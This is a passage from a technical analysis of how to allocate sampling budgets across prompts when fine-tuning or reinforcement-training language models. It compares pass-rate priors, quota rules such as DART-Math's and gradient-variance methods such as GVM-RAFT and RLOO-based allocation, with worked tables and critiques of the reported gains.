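An allocation rule still needs a number for these prompts. The raw estimate is k/n, which is zero. A uniform prior, with α = β = 1, treats all pass rates as equally likely and gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). A third option is to fit α and β to the whole prompt pool by maximum likelihood. Under a Beta prior, the probability of k passes in n samples is

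C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient and B is the beta function. For a pool of mathematics problems measured with the model Qwen3-4B, Koyluoglu obtained α = 0.3231 and β = 0.3045. This distribution puts most prompts near 0 or 1. It places about 10% of them below a pass rate of 0.005, compared with 0.5% under the uniform prior.

The table shows all three estimates for the worked set after a pilot of eight samples per prompt, assuming each prompt gets its most likely result. The last three columns show the remaining 224 samples divided in proportion to 1/p.

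| True pass rate | Passes in 8 | Raw estimate | Uniform prior | Fitted prior | Samples, uniform prior | Samples, fitted prior | Samples, true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.849 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.153 | 43 | 24 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 85 | 98 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 85 | 98 | 198 |

When every sample has failed, the raw estimate gives no allocation, because the rule would divide by zero. Some implementations avoid this by adding a small constant or setting a minimum. That is also an assumption about hard prompts, but a cruder one than a prior, because the estimate is the same after 8 failures as after 64. With the uniform prior, the estimate falls from 0.10 after 8 failures to 0.015 after 64. With the fitted prior, it falls from 0.037 to 0.005.

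The fitted prior moves samples away from the two easier prompts, but neither prior can distinguish the two hardest, because they produced identical results. Even 0.037 is too high for a typical prompt with eight failures. Under the fitted prior, half of such prompts have pass rates below about 0.011, and a minority with much higher rates pulls up the average. Allocating in proportion to 1/√p reduces the effect of such errors, since an estimate 7.5 times too high lowers a prompt's relative allocation by a factor of only 2.7.

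A cap is necessary whatever the prior. After any number of failures without a pass, the expected value of 1/p is infinite under both priors, because both put too much probability near zero. A Beta prior also cannot represent a group of prompts with pass rates of exactly zero, such as those with incorrect reference answers. Koyluoglu notes that results from eight samples do not uniquely determine the distribution of pass rates. A developer could learn more by drawing a few hundred samples for each of a random selection of the prompts that failed every time.

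### Bias from stopping at a success

If sampling continues until k responses have passed, the last sample is always a pass. Dividing k by the total number of samples, N, therefore overestimates the pass rate. With k = 1, the average estimate is −p ln p/(1 − p), which is 0.027 for a prompt whose true rate is 0.005. For larger k and small p, the estimate is too high by a factor of about k/(k − 1).

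For k of at least 2, leaving out the final sample gives an unbiased estimate, (k − 1)/(N − 1). The probability that N equals m is

C(m − 1, k − 1) p^k (1 − p)^(m − k).

Multiplying the probability that the kth pass arrives on sample m by (k − 1)/(m − 1) changes its binomial coefficient to C(m − 2, k − 2). The product is p times the probability that the (k − 1)th pass arrives on sample m − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all m, so the average estimate is p.

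The correction also works with a cap. If a prompt reaches its cap of M samples with only j passes, the estimate is j/M. In both cases, the estimate equals the probability that the first sample passed, given how the sampling ended. The first sample passes with probability p, so the estimate averages to p over all possible endings.

A rule that divides by p needs an estimate of 1/p. Without a cap, N/k is an unbiased estimate, because k passes take k/p samples on average. Inverting the corrected estimate of p would introduce bias. At p = 0.005 and k = 2, the inverse, (N − 1)/(k − 1), averages 399 instead of 200.

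Other adaptive schemes have a similar bias. Xiong and colleagues' sequential method draws responses in rounds and divides total passes by total samples. A round can include further samples after the one that meets the target, so the (k − 1)/(N − 1) correction does not apply exactly. Extending a pilot only when it fails also biases the estimate upward. If a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets eight samples, and another 56 only if all eight fail, the estimate from all its samples averages 0.079. The first eight samples alone still give an unbiased estimate, because their number did not depend on the results.

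### Comparing predictions with results

A developer can check any of these estimators by recording each prediction before drawing new samples, then grouping prompts by predicted pass rate and comparing each group's average prediction with its observed pass rate. For 500 prompts with predictions near 0.04 and eight new samples each, the expected number of passes is 160, with a standard deviation of about 12, or somewhat more if the prompts differ. If only 40 samples pass, the predictions are about four times too high.

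The groups should be based on predicted pass rates, not on the latest results. If a group consists of prompts that have just failed eight times, its pass rate will rise over the next eight samples even if the model has not changed, because some of those prompts were unlucky, and the rise would look like learning.

Mean absolute error, which Nguyen and colleagues report, is a poor measure of accuracy on hard prompts. Predicting 0.04 for a prompt whose pass rate p is 0.005 is an error of only 0.035, but it makes 1/p one-eighth of its true value. Mean absolute error also includes noise in the observed pass rates. With eight samples and a true pass rate of 0.5, predicting the true rate exactly still gives an average error of 0.137.

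Totals for the whole pool can hide large errors too. Koyluoglu's prior, fitted to Qwen3-4B, predicts that 52.3% of prompts will have all passes or all failures in eight samples. The actual figure for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was 51.4%. But the prior predicts all failures on 24.9% of prompts and all passes on 27.4%, while the smaller model had 34.3% and 17.1%. These errors almost cancel in the total, but an allocation rule based on this prior would treat many of the smaller model's hardest prompts as easier than they are.

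## Filling quotas of accepted responses for a fine-tuning dataset

A developer who builds a fine-tuning dataset only once can set a quota of accepted responses for each prompt and keep sampling until the prompt meets it, rather than predict how many raw samples it needs. A rough estimate of the pass rate still helps in planning the total sample budget, but an error in that estimate wastes some samples without changing the final mixture.

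### Running the procedure

The developer should choose the quota, k, and the cap on draws, M, together. A prompt with a pass rate of k/M has about an even chance of filling its quota before it reaches the cap, so k/M is roughly the lowest pass rate at which prompts can be expected to fill their quotas. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) stopped at 8 kept solutions or 24 draws, which suits pass rates above one third. Its problems were easy enough that 577 of 579 yielded eight distinct correct solutions. At a pass rate of 0.005, a quota of eight would need a cap of about 1,600.

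Sampling proceeds in rounds because graphics processors work fastest when they generate many responses at once. After each round, the filter runs and prompts that have met their quota drop out. A sensible size for a prompt's next round is the number of accepted responses it still lacks divided by its estimated pass rate, up to what remains under the cap. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler schedule that needs no estimates. It gives every problem two attempts, then 10 more to each problem with no correct response, then 100 more to each that still has none.

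Duplicate responses should be removed before accepted ones are counted, or a prompt can fill its quota with copies of one solution. Raising the sampling temperature makes copies rarer. Tong and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8 for the DART-Math datasets and chose 1.6, because higher temperatures gave more varied responses and produced correct answers to more questions sooner, but 1.7 and above produced nonsense. A question that appears twice in the prompt set gets two quotas. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared exact deduplication, approximate deduplication and no deduplication of questions, and found no clear trend in the trained models' scores.

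The developer should record how many raw samples each prompt used, how many passed, how many distinct responses remained, and whether the prompt reached its cap. A prompt that reached the cap with nothing accepted may be too hard, or its reference answer may be wrong. Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, checked for wrong answers by generating 16 solutions to each problem at the model's highest reasoning setting. If all 16 disagreed with the answer taken from an internet forum, they replaced the forum answer with the most common of the 16. They inspected such cases by hand and found that the forum answers were typically noisy or incomplete. But if a problem is too hard for the model, this rule would substitute a wrong answer.

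### Quotas on the worked set

On average, equal quotas divide the budget of 256 samples the same way as sample counts proportional to 1/p. Each prompt gets about 1.1 accepted responses, and 88% of the samples go to the hardest prompt. The number of samples needed to fill the quotas is very uncertain, with about a 32% chance that even a quota of one per prompt will need more than 256. Most of this uncertainty averages out in a large dataset. With 10,000 prompts and the same mix of pass rates, the standard deviation of the total number of samples is less than 2% of its mean.

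Under any stopping rule, the expected number of accepted responses from a prompt is its pass rate times the expected number of raw samples, so no rule reduces the average number of samples a hard prompt needs per accepted response. Rules differ only in how they distribute samples across prompts and how many accepted responses they discard. The table compares five rules, using averages over many prompts like these four.

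| Rule | Raw samples | Kept at 0.8 | Kept at 0.2 | Kept at 0.05 | Kept at 0.005 | Hardest prompt's share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation, keep everything | 256 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Equal allocation, keep at most 3 | 256 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Rounds of 2, 10 and 100 | 189 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Equal quotas | 256 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 88% |
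| Quotas proportional to the failure rate | 256 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% |

Keeping at most three responses per prompt reduces the imbalance from 160:1 to about 9:1 without extra sampling, but it discards 87% of the accepted responses. The schedule of rounds balances the three easier prompts fairly well with fewer samples, but it leaves the hardest prompt with no accepted responses 57% of the time. Only the two quota rules give the hardest prompt as many accepted responses as the others, and they use nearly the whole sample budget on it.

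The last two rows are almost the same except for the easy prompts. The two hardest prompts have failure rates of 0.95 and 0.995, so quotas proportional to the failure rate are nearly equal for them. The main effect of these quotas is to reduce the number of responses from easy prompts.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) limited how many successful responses it kept per task when training models to fix software bugs. The model made 30 attempts at each task, and the dataset included at most two successful ones, with priority to those with the fewest steps. For a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, this worked slightly better than training on every success, and training was faster. A lower limit made the dataset too small, while a high one overrepresented easy tasks. After two rounds of sampling and training, the 7B model solved 10% of benchmark tasks, up from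 7%, but a 32B model improved only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

### The DART-Math experiment

The main evidence for quotas comes from two datasets that Tong and colleagues built in 2024 from the roughly 15,000 training questions of GSM8K and MATH. One has a quota of 40 correct responses per question. The other has quotas proportional to each question's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest questions and at least one for every question. Each dataset contains about 590,000 examples. In the second, there are on average 8.5 responses per GSM8K question and 107 per Level 5 MATH question.

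Tong and colleagues generated all the responses with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a mathematics specialist, and then fine-tuned four other models on them. The specialist's pass rates therefore determined the quotas, so equal quotas correspond only loosely to maximizing the average log pass rate of the models being trained. They compared the quotas with ordinary rejection sampling from the same specialist, using the same number of samples per question and a final dataset of the same size. The table below gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and its last two columns compare proportional quotas with ordinary sampling.

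| Base model | Ordinary sampling, average | Equal quotas, average | Proportional quotas, average | Change on MATH | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 | +6.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 | +6.9 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 | +0.8 on average, +3.0 on MATH | −0.7 |

The two weaker general models gained 3.1 to 4.5 points, while DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B gained about 1. Most of DeepSeekMath-7B's gain came from one benchmark, TheoremQA, which rose by 5.0 points with proportional quotas, while CollegeMath fell by 1.2. Tong and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given the stronger models most of what they could learn from these questions, so new questions would help more than new answers. Their scaling tests on MATH fit this explanation. Increasing the training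 set from a few thousand examples to nearly a million raised DeepSeekMath-7B's score by about 3 points, compared with more than 20 for the two weaker models.

Proportional quotas lowered every model's GSM8K score by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Equal quotas did not lower GSM8K scores, probably because they give each question nearly five times as many responses. A developer who cares about both easy and hard questions gets most of the benefit from equal quotas.

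The experiment held dataset size constant, but the quota datasets required more raw samples. It therefore shows which mixture works better for a given amount of training, but not that quotas are the best use of a fixed sampling budget, since equal allocation of the same number of raw samples would have produced a larger dataset.

### What the quotas cost

With a cap of 2,048 raw samples per question, more than 90% of questions met the equal quota, using about 5 million samples in total. With proportional quotas, reaching 90% required a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples. Both caps imply a pass-rate threshold of about 2% (40/2,048 and 192/8,000). Most questions were therefore above that threshold, and the experiment provides little evidence about prompts like the hardest one in the worked set.

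Each question that misses its quota uses its whole cap of samples. If 10% of the 15,000 questions missed their quota at a cap of 2,048, they would take about 3 million of the 5 million samples. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million, because they first collected a pool with a quota of 192 for every question and filled more than 95% of those quotas. Easy questions account for little of this, since 192 responses to each question would have taken only about 2.9 million samples if every sample had passed. They think that filling 85% or 90% of the quotas might work about as well, but they did not test this.

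The 150 million samples took about 160 days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At the speed Tong and colleagues report, 35,000 samples an hour, 5 million would take about 6 days and 15 million about 18. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the finished dataset for three epochs takes about 3 days on one A100, so sampling took roughly 50 times as much computing as one training run. They argue that this is acceptable because many people can train many models on a published dataset. The argument is weaker for a developer who samples from the current model and has to sample again after each update.

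### One guaranteed response

A rule that requires less sampling would guarantee every question one accepted response and leave the rest of the mixture unchanged. Tong and colleagues tested this on both the easiest and the hardest questions. When the dataset is small, proportional quotas can round down to zero for easy questions, and in that case guaranteeing each one a response raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. The datasets already included a human-written solution to every question, but those solutions are less detailed than the generated ones. The benefit shrank as the dataset grew and easy questions received responses anyway.

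Adding one correct response for each hard question that ordinary sampling had left without one did not significantly improve results on MATH. Tong and colleagues conclude that complex problems need more examples. A model that can almost solve an easy question may need only one example of a full solution, whereas a hard question may require steps that the model rarely produces. A simpler explanation is that the addition was too small to change the result much, whether or not hard questions need more examples. Ordinary sampling had left about 15% of the 7,500 MATH questions without a correct response, so one for each would add about 1,100 responses to the full dataset of 590,000, or 0.2%.

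In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) also argue that a model may not learn a hard problem from one solution. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems and compared it with the same model trained on one solution to each of 32,000 problems. Before any reinforcement learning, the model trained on several solutions per problem did better on two of four mathematics benchmarks and worse on the other two, which is weak support for their argument. Guha and colleagues found that, for mathematics datasets of the same size, training on 4 or 16 answers per question worked better than training on one. Their comparison covered questions of all difficulties, so it is stronger evidence for using several answers per question in general than for adding answers to hard questions in particular.

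### Later datasets and stronger models

Most of the large open datasets of 2025 handle difficulty without quotas. OpenMathReasoning, which Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, comes closest to using them. They sampled up to 32 solutions per problem from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with more for harder problems that had known answers. They judged hardness by a third model's pass rate over 32 attempts. Filtering reduced 5.2 million solutions to 3.2 million. They did not compare this allocation with an equal one, so the dataset's success does not show that the extra samples helped.

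Moshkov and colleagues tested extra training on hard problems. After the main fine-tuning, they ran a second round using only olympiad problems with pass rates of at most 0.3 and solutions of at least 5,000 tokens. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 55.1% to 58.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 61.3% to 62.5% at 7 billion and from 62.9% to 65.2% at 14 billion. When the models could run code, results stayed level or fell slightly, and the 32-billion-parameter model got somewhat worse, so they left it out of the second round. The gains may also come from longer solutions or from more training.

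Guha and colleagues drew 16 answers to every question and kept them all, after finding that none of the answer filters they tested clearly beat training on everything. Without a filter, every question contributes the same number of training examples. To control difficulty, they selected the questions that a language model rated hardest or answered at greatest length. This improved results by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code over random selection. The approach depends on a teacher model whose wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, which a developer training a model on its own output may not have.

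Du and colleagues also used equal counts, generating eight solutions in each of six settings and removing the wrong ones. They used the pass rate only to drop problems that the model solved at least 80% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, which cut one set from 175,000 problems to 85,000 and another from 651,000 to 262,000. In the worked set, the same threshold would remove the easiest prompt and reduce the largest imbalance from 160:1 to 40:1. But *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, reports that filtering by difficulty lowered performance and attributes this to less varied answers.

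None of these reports repeats the DART-Math comparison with a stronger model or contradicts its results. Their focus on finding harder questions fits the small gains that Tong and colleagues measured on their stronger base models.

*HS-STaR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against favouring the hardest prompts. The researchers measured a 3-billion-parameter model's pass rate on each problem with 100 samples, then spent a fixed budget, averaging eight responses per problem across the dataset, on one difficulty group at a time. Problems with pass rates between 12.5% and 87.5% gave better results than easier or harder ones. The full method, which finds such problems with three trial samples per problem, beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.2 points on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

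Two features of the *HS-STaR* experiments favour the middle group. Training used preference pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect response, and a problem that the model nearly always fails yields few pairs. The budget also averaged only eight samples per problem, compared with roughly 10,000 raw samples per question for DART-Math. Eight samples cannot fill a useful quota at a pass rate of 0.005, and they produce more training data when used on other problems.

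Better coverage of hard problems can help a model trained on its own output. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) collected correct solutions to 32,737 problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had solved at most once in four tries. Injecting random embeddings during sampling made the solutions more varied and yielded correct ones for more of the problems. Fine-tuning on these solutions gave a score 1.66 points higher than fine-tuning on solutions from ordinary sampling, although their dataset was larger as well as broader.

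Changing how the model samples may also help more than raising the cap on attempts. In software engineering, *FailForge* (2026) found that going from 5 to 10 attempts per task recovered only a small portion of the failed tasks, and concluded that the remaining failures reflect missing abilities. Ten attempts are too few to establish that, since a task with a pass rate of 0.02 has only a 10% chance of succeeding in five more tries. The paper also found that turning the failed attempts into written guidance and trying again recovered nearly twice as many solvable tasks as further ordinary sampling with the same budget. Guided responses no longer come from the original prompt alone, so their success rate doesn't measure that prompt's pass rate, and the developer should record them separately.

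## Dividing a fixed budget to reduce gradient noise

Quotas suit a dataset that a developer builds once. A developer who draws new samples every few updates uses them to estimate the gradient of the objective, and this estimate is noisy because it comes from a limited number of responses. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 divide the budget across prompts to minimize the total noise.

Noise here means variance, the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient and the exact one. If a single sample of a prompt has variance v, the average of n samples has variance v/n, and one more sample lowers it by about v/n². If this reduction is larger for one prompt than for another, moving a sample from the second prompt to the first lowers the total variance. The best division therefore makes v/n² equal for every prompt, so n is proportional to √v.

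It is easy to leave out the square root and allocate samples in proportion to v, which gives noisy prompts too many. If m prompts share N samples equally, the total noise is m/N times the sum of the v's. Allocating in proportion to v gives exactly the same total, so it is no better than an equal split.

### The rule for the average log pass rate

Yao and colleagues applied this argument to repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which they call RAFT, and named the result GVM-RAFT, for gradient variance minimization. Their objective is the average log pass rate. In their estimator, an accepted response contributes its gradient divided by np, and a rejected response contributes nothing. If G is the root-mean-square size of the gradients of accepted responses, one raw sample has a mean squared contribution of p × G²/(np)², or G²/(n²p). Adding up n samples per prompt, then all the prompts, bounds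 the total variance by

Σ G²/(pn).

The single-sample variance v is at most G²/p, because the mean square also includes the square of the average gradient, which is not noise. Under this bound, the best n is proportional to G/√p. If G is the same for every prompt, this gives the same sample counts as Xiong and colleagues' hybrid rule (13, 26, 52 and 165 for the worked set), and the bound is 47% lower than under equal allocation. Equal quotas, which on average make n proportional to 1/p, give the same bound as equal allocation.

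Even 165 samples leave a 44% chance that the hardest prompt has no accepted response, and some prompts have no correct response to find. Yao and colleagues therefore multiply each prompt's term in the bound by 1/(1 + α/p^β), which discounts the noise on nearly impossible prompts. The best allocation becomes

n ∝ G / √(p + α/p^(β−1)).

They set α to 0.001 and β to 2. With equal G, the number of samples is then largest where p + α/p is smallest. The derivative of that expression is 1 − α/p², which is zero at p = √α, or about 0.032. Below that pass rate, the allocation falls towards zero as p decreases. The worked set gets about 31, 61, 104 and 61 samples, so the hardest prompt, whose discount factor is 1/41, receives as many as the prompt with a pass rate of 0.2.

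The gradual decline below 0.032 has almost no effect in practice, because the rule uses pass rates estimated from a pilot batch. The lowest estimate above zero is 0.125 with eight pilot samples and 0.031, at the peak, with 32. The rule is therefore close to G/√p for prompts with at least one success in the pilot and zero for the rest, so changing α within a reasonable range would make little difference.

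To save time when estimating G, Yao and colleagues compute gradients for only one layer of the network. Whether they used the first layer or the last made little difference to the allocation. They chose to sum the gradient over a response's tokens rather than average it, which moved samples towards prompts with low pass rates. Two developers using the same formula can therefore get different allocations if they measure gradient size differently.

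### Why the average pass rate needs a different rule

For the average pass rate, the usual estimator gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, subtracts a baseline close to p, and multiplies the result by the response's gradient. The squared multiplier averages p(1 − p). If gradients are about the same size for accepted and rejected responses, the noise from n samples is proportional to p(1 − p)/n, and the best allocation is

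n ∝ √(p(1 − p)).

The prompts in the worked set now get about 94, 94, 51 and 17 samples. The hardest prompt, which got the most under the previous rule, now gets the fewest.

Both rules are correct for their own objectives. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the same error in estimating ∇p becomes 200 times larger at a pass rate of 0.005. Under the plain pass-rate objective, a prompt with this pass rate produces little noise because nearly all its responses receive the same reward. For a general objective f(p), the best n is proportional to f′(p) times the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate of ∇p. With f′(p) = 1/p and a baseline, this gives √((1 − p)/p), which is nearly 1/√p for hard prompts. Fine-tuning on accepted responses has no baseline, which explains the remaining difference on easy prompts.

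GRPO falls between the two. In large groups, its weight on ∇p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which exactly cancels the standard deviation. If gradient sizes are equal, splitting the budget equally across prompts therefore minimizes GRPO's noise in large groups.

The table shows the noise in both objectives for each way of dividing the worked set's 256 samples. Values are relative to equal allocation, which is 1 in each column. All gradients have the same size.

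| Samples proportional to | Samples per prompt, easiest to hardest | Noise, average log p | Noise, average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal allocation) | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/√p | 13, 26, 52, 165 | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| 1/√p with the discount | 31, 61, 104, 61 | 1.02 | 1.4 |
| 1/p | 1.4, 5.7, 22.6, 226 | 1 | 25 |
| √(p(1 − p)) | 94, 94, 51, 17 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| p(1 − p) | 110, 110, 33, 3 | 17 | 1 |

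An allocation rule that matches the objective removes 47% of the gradient noise for log p and 20% for the pass rate, but a mismatched rule more than triples the noise. Equal allocation is therefore safer for a developer who doesn't know which objective the loss function implements.

The calculation also assumes that the loss divides by each prompt's sample count, so that extra samples reduce noise without giving the prompt more weight. The GRPO version of Yao and colleagues' method violates this assumption because it splits a prompt's samples into groups of four and treats each group as a separate copy of the prompt. A prompt with 40 samples therefore counts ten times as much as a prompt with four. Any gain from that version could come from the new weights rather than lower noise.

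### What GVM-RAFT gained

Yao and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on a large set of mathematics problems. Their baseline was RAFT++, a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that corrects for changes in the model between sampling and training. They scored each model by its average accuracy on five benchmarks, using eight answers per problem.

For the smaller model, the five-benchmark average rose from 36.4 with equal allocation to 39.6 with GVM-RAFT. About half of that gain came from AMC23, where the score rose by 7.8 points. For the larger model, the average rose only from 49.06 to 49.13, and scores fell on three of the five benchmarks. The GRPO version raised the smaller model's average from 38.1 to 40.4 and the larger model's from 49.07 to 49.86. Yao and colleagues say the larger model converged faster than the baselines and reached comparable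 final performance.

The two RAFT++ runs differed in more than their allocation. Both limited the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, but the upper limit was 1.28 for ordinary RAFT++ and 1.4, later 1.35, for GVM-RAFT. A higher limit lets the model learn faster from unlikely responses, so it may explain some of the improvement. The GRPO runs did not use the higher limit.

GVM-RAFT's claimed speed-up is twofold with eight samples per prompt and fourfold with 32, but it is measured in update steps, which leaves out the pilot. The pilot was as large as the main budget in both settings, and the published algorithm uses it only to set the allocation, so GVM-RAFT generated twice as many responses per update as the baseline. Counting all generated responses halves both speed-ups, so the twofold one disappears and the fourfold one becomes twofold. Another chart in the paper measures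 progress in samples, but it also counts only the main budget. Neither measure includes the extra computation needed to find gradient sizes.

### Whole numbers of samples for small groups

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the pilot by predicting pass rates from results on similar prompts. They worked out the allocation for two relatives of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation and therefore target the plain pass rate. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the mean of the other responses' rewards. With a = 4σ²p(1 − p), where σ² is the variance of the gradient sizes, the noise from n samples is

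a(n − 1)/n² for Dr. GRPO, and a/(n − 1) for RLOO.

The factor of 4 comes from scoring responses as 1 or −1. For large n, both formulas again give the √(p(1 − p)) rule.

The Dr. GRPO formula gives zero noise at n = 1, because a single response's reward equals its group mean and so produces no gradient. A method that only minimized noise could therefore leave many prompts with one useless sample each. Nguyen and colleagues require at least three samples per prompt. With this minimum, noise also falls as n grows, by less with each added sample, so the problem has a single best solution. They cap the number of samples too, because very many responses to one prompt may cause overfitting.

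The method first solves the problem allowing fractional samples. For RLOO, each prompt gets n = 1 + √(a/λ) samples, or the nearest limit if that value is out of range. Bisection finds the λ at which the samples add up to the budget. Dr. GRPO needs the same search, but with n defined by λ = a(n − 2)/n³. The method then rounds every n down and gives out the leftover samples one at a time, each to the prompt whose noise it reduces most.

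For RLOO on the worked set, the fractional solution is 93.6, 93.6, 51.5 and 17.3 samples. Rounding down leaves two samples over, which go to the two easiest prompts, giving 94, 94, 51 and 17. The limits matter more with a typical training budget. At an average of eight samples per prompt, the same four prompts get 11, 11, 7 and 3, and the hardest gets 3 only because of the minimum.

The formulas assume that a response's reward is unrelated to the size of its gradient and that σ² is the same for every prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tested both assumptions on 600 questions with 16 responses each, at three points in training, and found no significant violation, though this does not show that the assumptions hold. Their derivation also ignores the direction of each gradient and uses only its length, so its noise term depends on how much the lengths vary. The noise in the gradient itself depends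 on the average squared length, which Yao and colleagues found to be generally larger on hard prompts.

The experiments trained three models for two epochs on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 32 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem.

| Model | Average samples per prompt | Dr. GRPO, equal | Dr. GRPO, adaptive | RLOO, equal | RLOO, adaptive |
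|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 | 19.0 | 23.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 19.0 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 21.8 |

Adaptive allocation did better in all twelve comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. On the 2025 AIME it did better in seven, worse in three and the same in two. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search tool, adaptive allocation raised the share of exactly correct answers on the Bamboogle benchmark from 20% to 23.2% with Dr. GRPO and from 10.4% to 17.6% with RLOO.

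The size of these gains is hard to trust because the equal-allocation baselines' scores are inconsistent. With n samples for every prompt, RLOO's update is exactly n/(n − 1) times Dr. GRPO's, which makes it 14% larger at n = 8. The two should perform almost identically, but the smallest model scored 7.9% with one and 3.4% with the other. Chance or an unintended difference between the runs can therefore change a score by more than the average gain.

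An ablation on the same model suggests the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their allocation with two simpler ones, one proportional to the failure rate and the other to the inverse of the variance. Without limits, the first would double the pass-rate noise on the worked set and the second would raise it about eightfold. Both still beat equal allocation on the 2024 AIME, scoring 6.8% and 4.9% against 3.4%. The full method scored highest, at 9.7%, which is consistent with the theory. But if allocations that add noise also improve on the baseline, lower noise cannot explain the whole improvement.

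### A proxy without the square root

*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler allocation that needs no pilot or prediction model. The paper proves that n should be proportional to σ, here the standard deviation of a prompt's gradient from one sample. Its program instead makes n proportional to an estimate of p(1 − p), based on all of that prompt's results so far. If k of G past responses passed, the estimate is k(G − k)/(G(G − 1)), which is unbiased for a fixed pass rate.

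Reward variance is p(1 − p), so under the proof, samples should be allocated in proportion to its square root. The method allocates them in proportion to the variance itself, which, without limits on n, gives exactly as much pass-rate noise as equal allocation. Fang and colleagues argue that prompts with balanced results also have more varied responses and hence larger gradients. That could justify a steeper rule than the square root, but they do not measure how much steeper. They also train with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes the dependence on p(1 − p) in large groups.

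Limiting each prompt to between 8 and 24 samples, with an average of 16, prevents most of the harm. The method redistributes whatever the limits leave over. The four prompts in the worked example would get 24, 24, 8 and 8 samples. Under the plain pass-rate objective, this split produces about 15% less noise than equal allocation, compared with 18% less for the square-root rule within the same limits. A prompt whose samples have never passed still gets eight samples, whereas GVM-RAFT would drop it.

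Fang and colleagues trained on DAPO-Math-17k and averaged three runs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, adding only the new allocation to GRPO raised the average score across six benchmarks from 37.2% to 38.4%. Their full method, DynaMO, reached 41.6%, but it also changes how strongly individual tokens affect each update. Removing the new allocation from DynaMO lowered the average to 39.9%. Both comparisons of the allocation hold the average number of samples fixed and generate no pilot responses, which makes them cleaner evidence than the GVM-RAFT speed-up, though for a smaller effect.

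The allocation alone added 2.6 points on the 2025 AIME but lowered the score on Minerva, a set of technical science problems, by 0.4. Yet removing the allocation from the full method lowered the Minerva score from 27.3% to 23.0%, the largest drop on any benchmark. Because the effect on Minerva changed sign, the average over all six benchmarks is more informative than any one of them.

### Counting noise by its effect on a target

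All these rules treat a unit of noise as equally harmful on every prompt. A developer who cares about a particular test or use could give more weight to the prompts that affect it. If w is a prompt's weight, minimizing the sum of wv/n makes n proportional to √(wv).

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, built a method of this kind for cases where the training problems differ from the target problems. The owner of the target problems keeps them private and returns only a measure of how each training prompt's gradient affects performance on them. The method uses this feedback both to choose prompts and to divide samples among them. A prompt's importance is the size of its effect, halved once for every group in its latest unbroken run of groups with equal rewards.

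Zhang and colleagues assume that the noise term v equals w² rather than measuring it, which makes n proportional to w^(3/2). They round n down and restrict it to between four and eight samples per prompt. The total budget also shrinks when many prompts in the batch have recently produced groups in which every sample got the same reward. Eight is the ordinary group size in their experiments, so the method can save samples on unhelpful prompts but cannot give a hard prompt more than usual.

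The main experiments used 10% of each of six mathematics benchmarks for feedback and the rest for testing. Over five runs each with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 50.3% accuracy (standard deviation 1.3 points), compared with 48.9% (standard deviation 1.5 points) for the best alternative. The method generated 3.0 million responses and the alternative 2.5 million.

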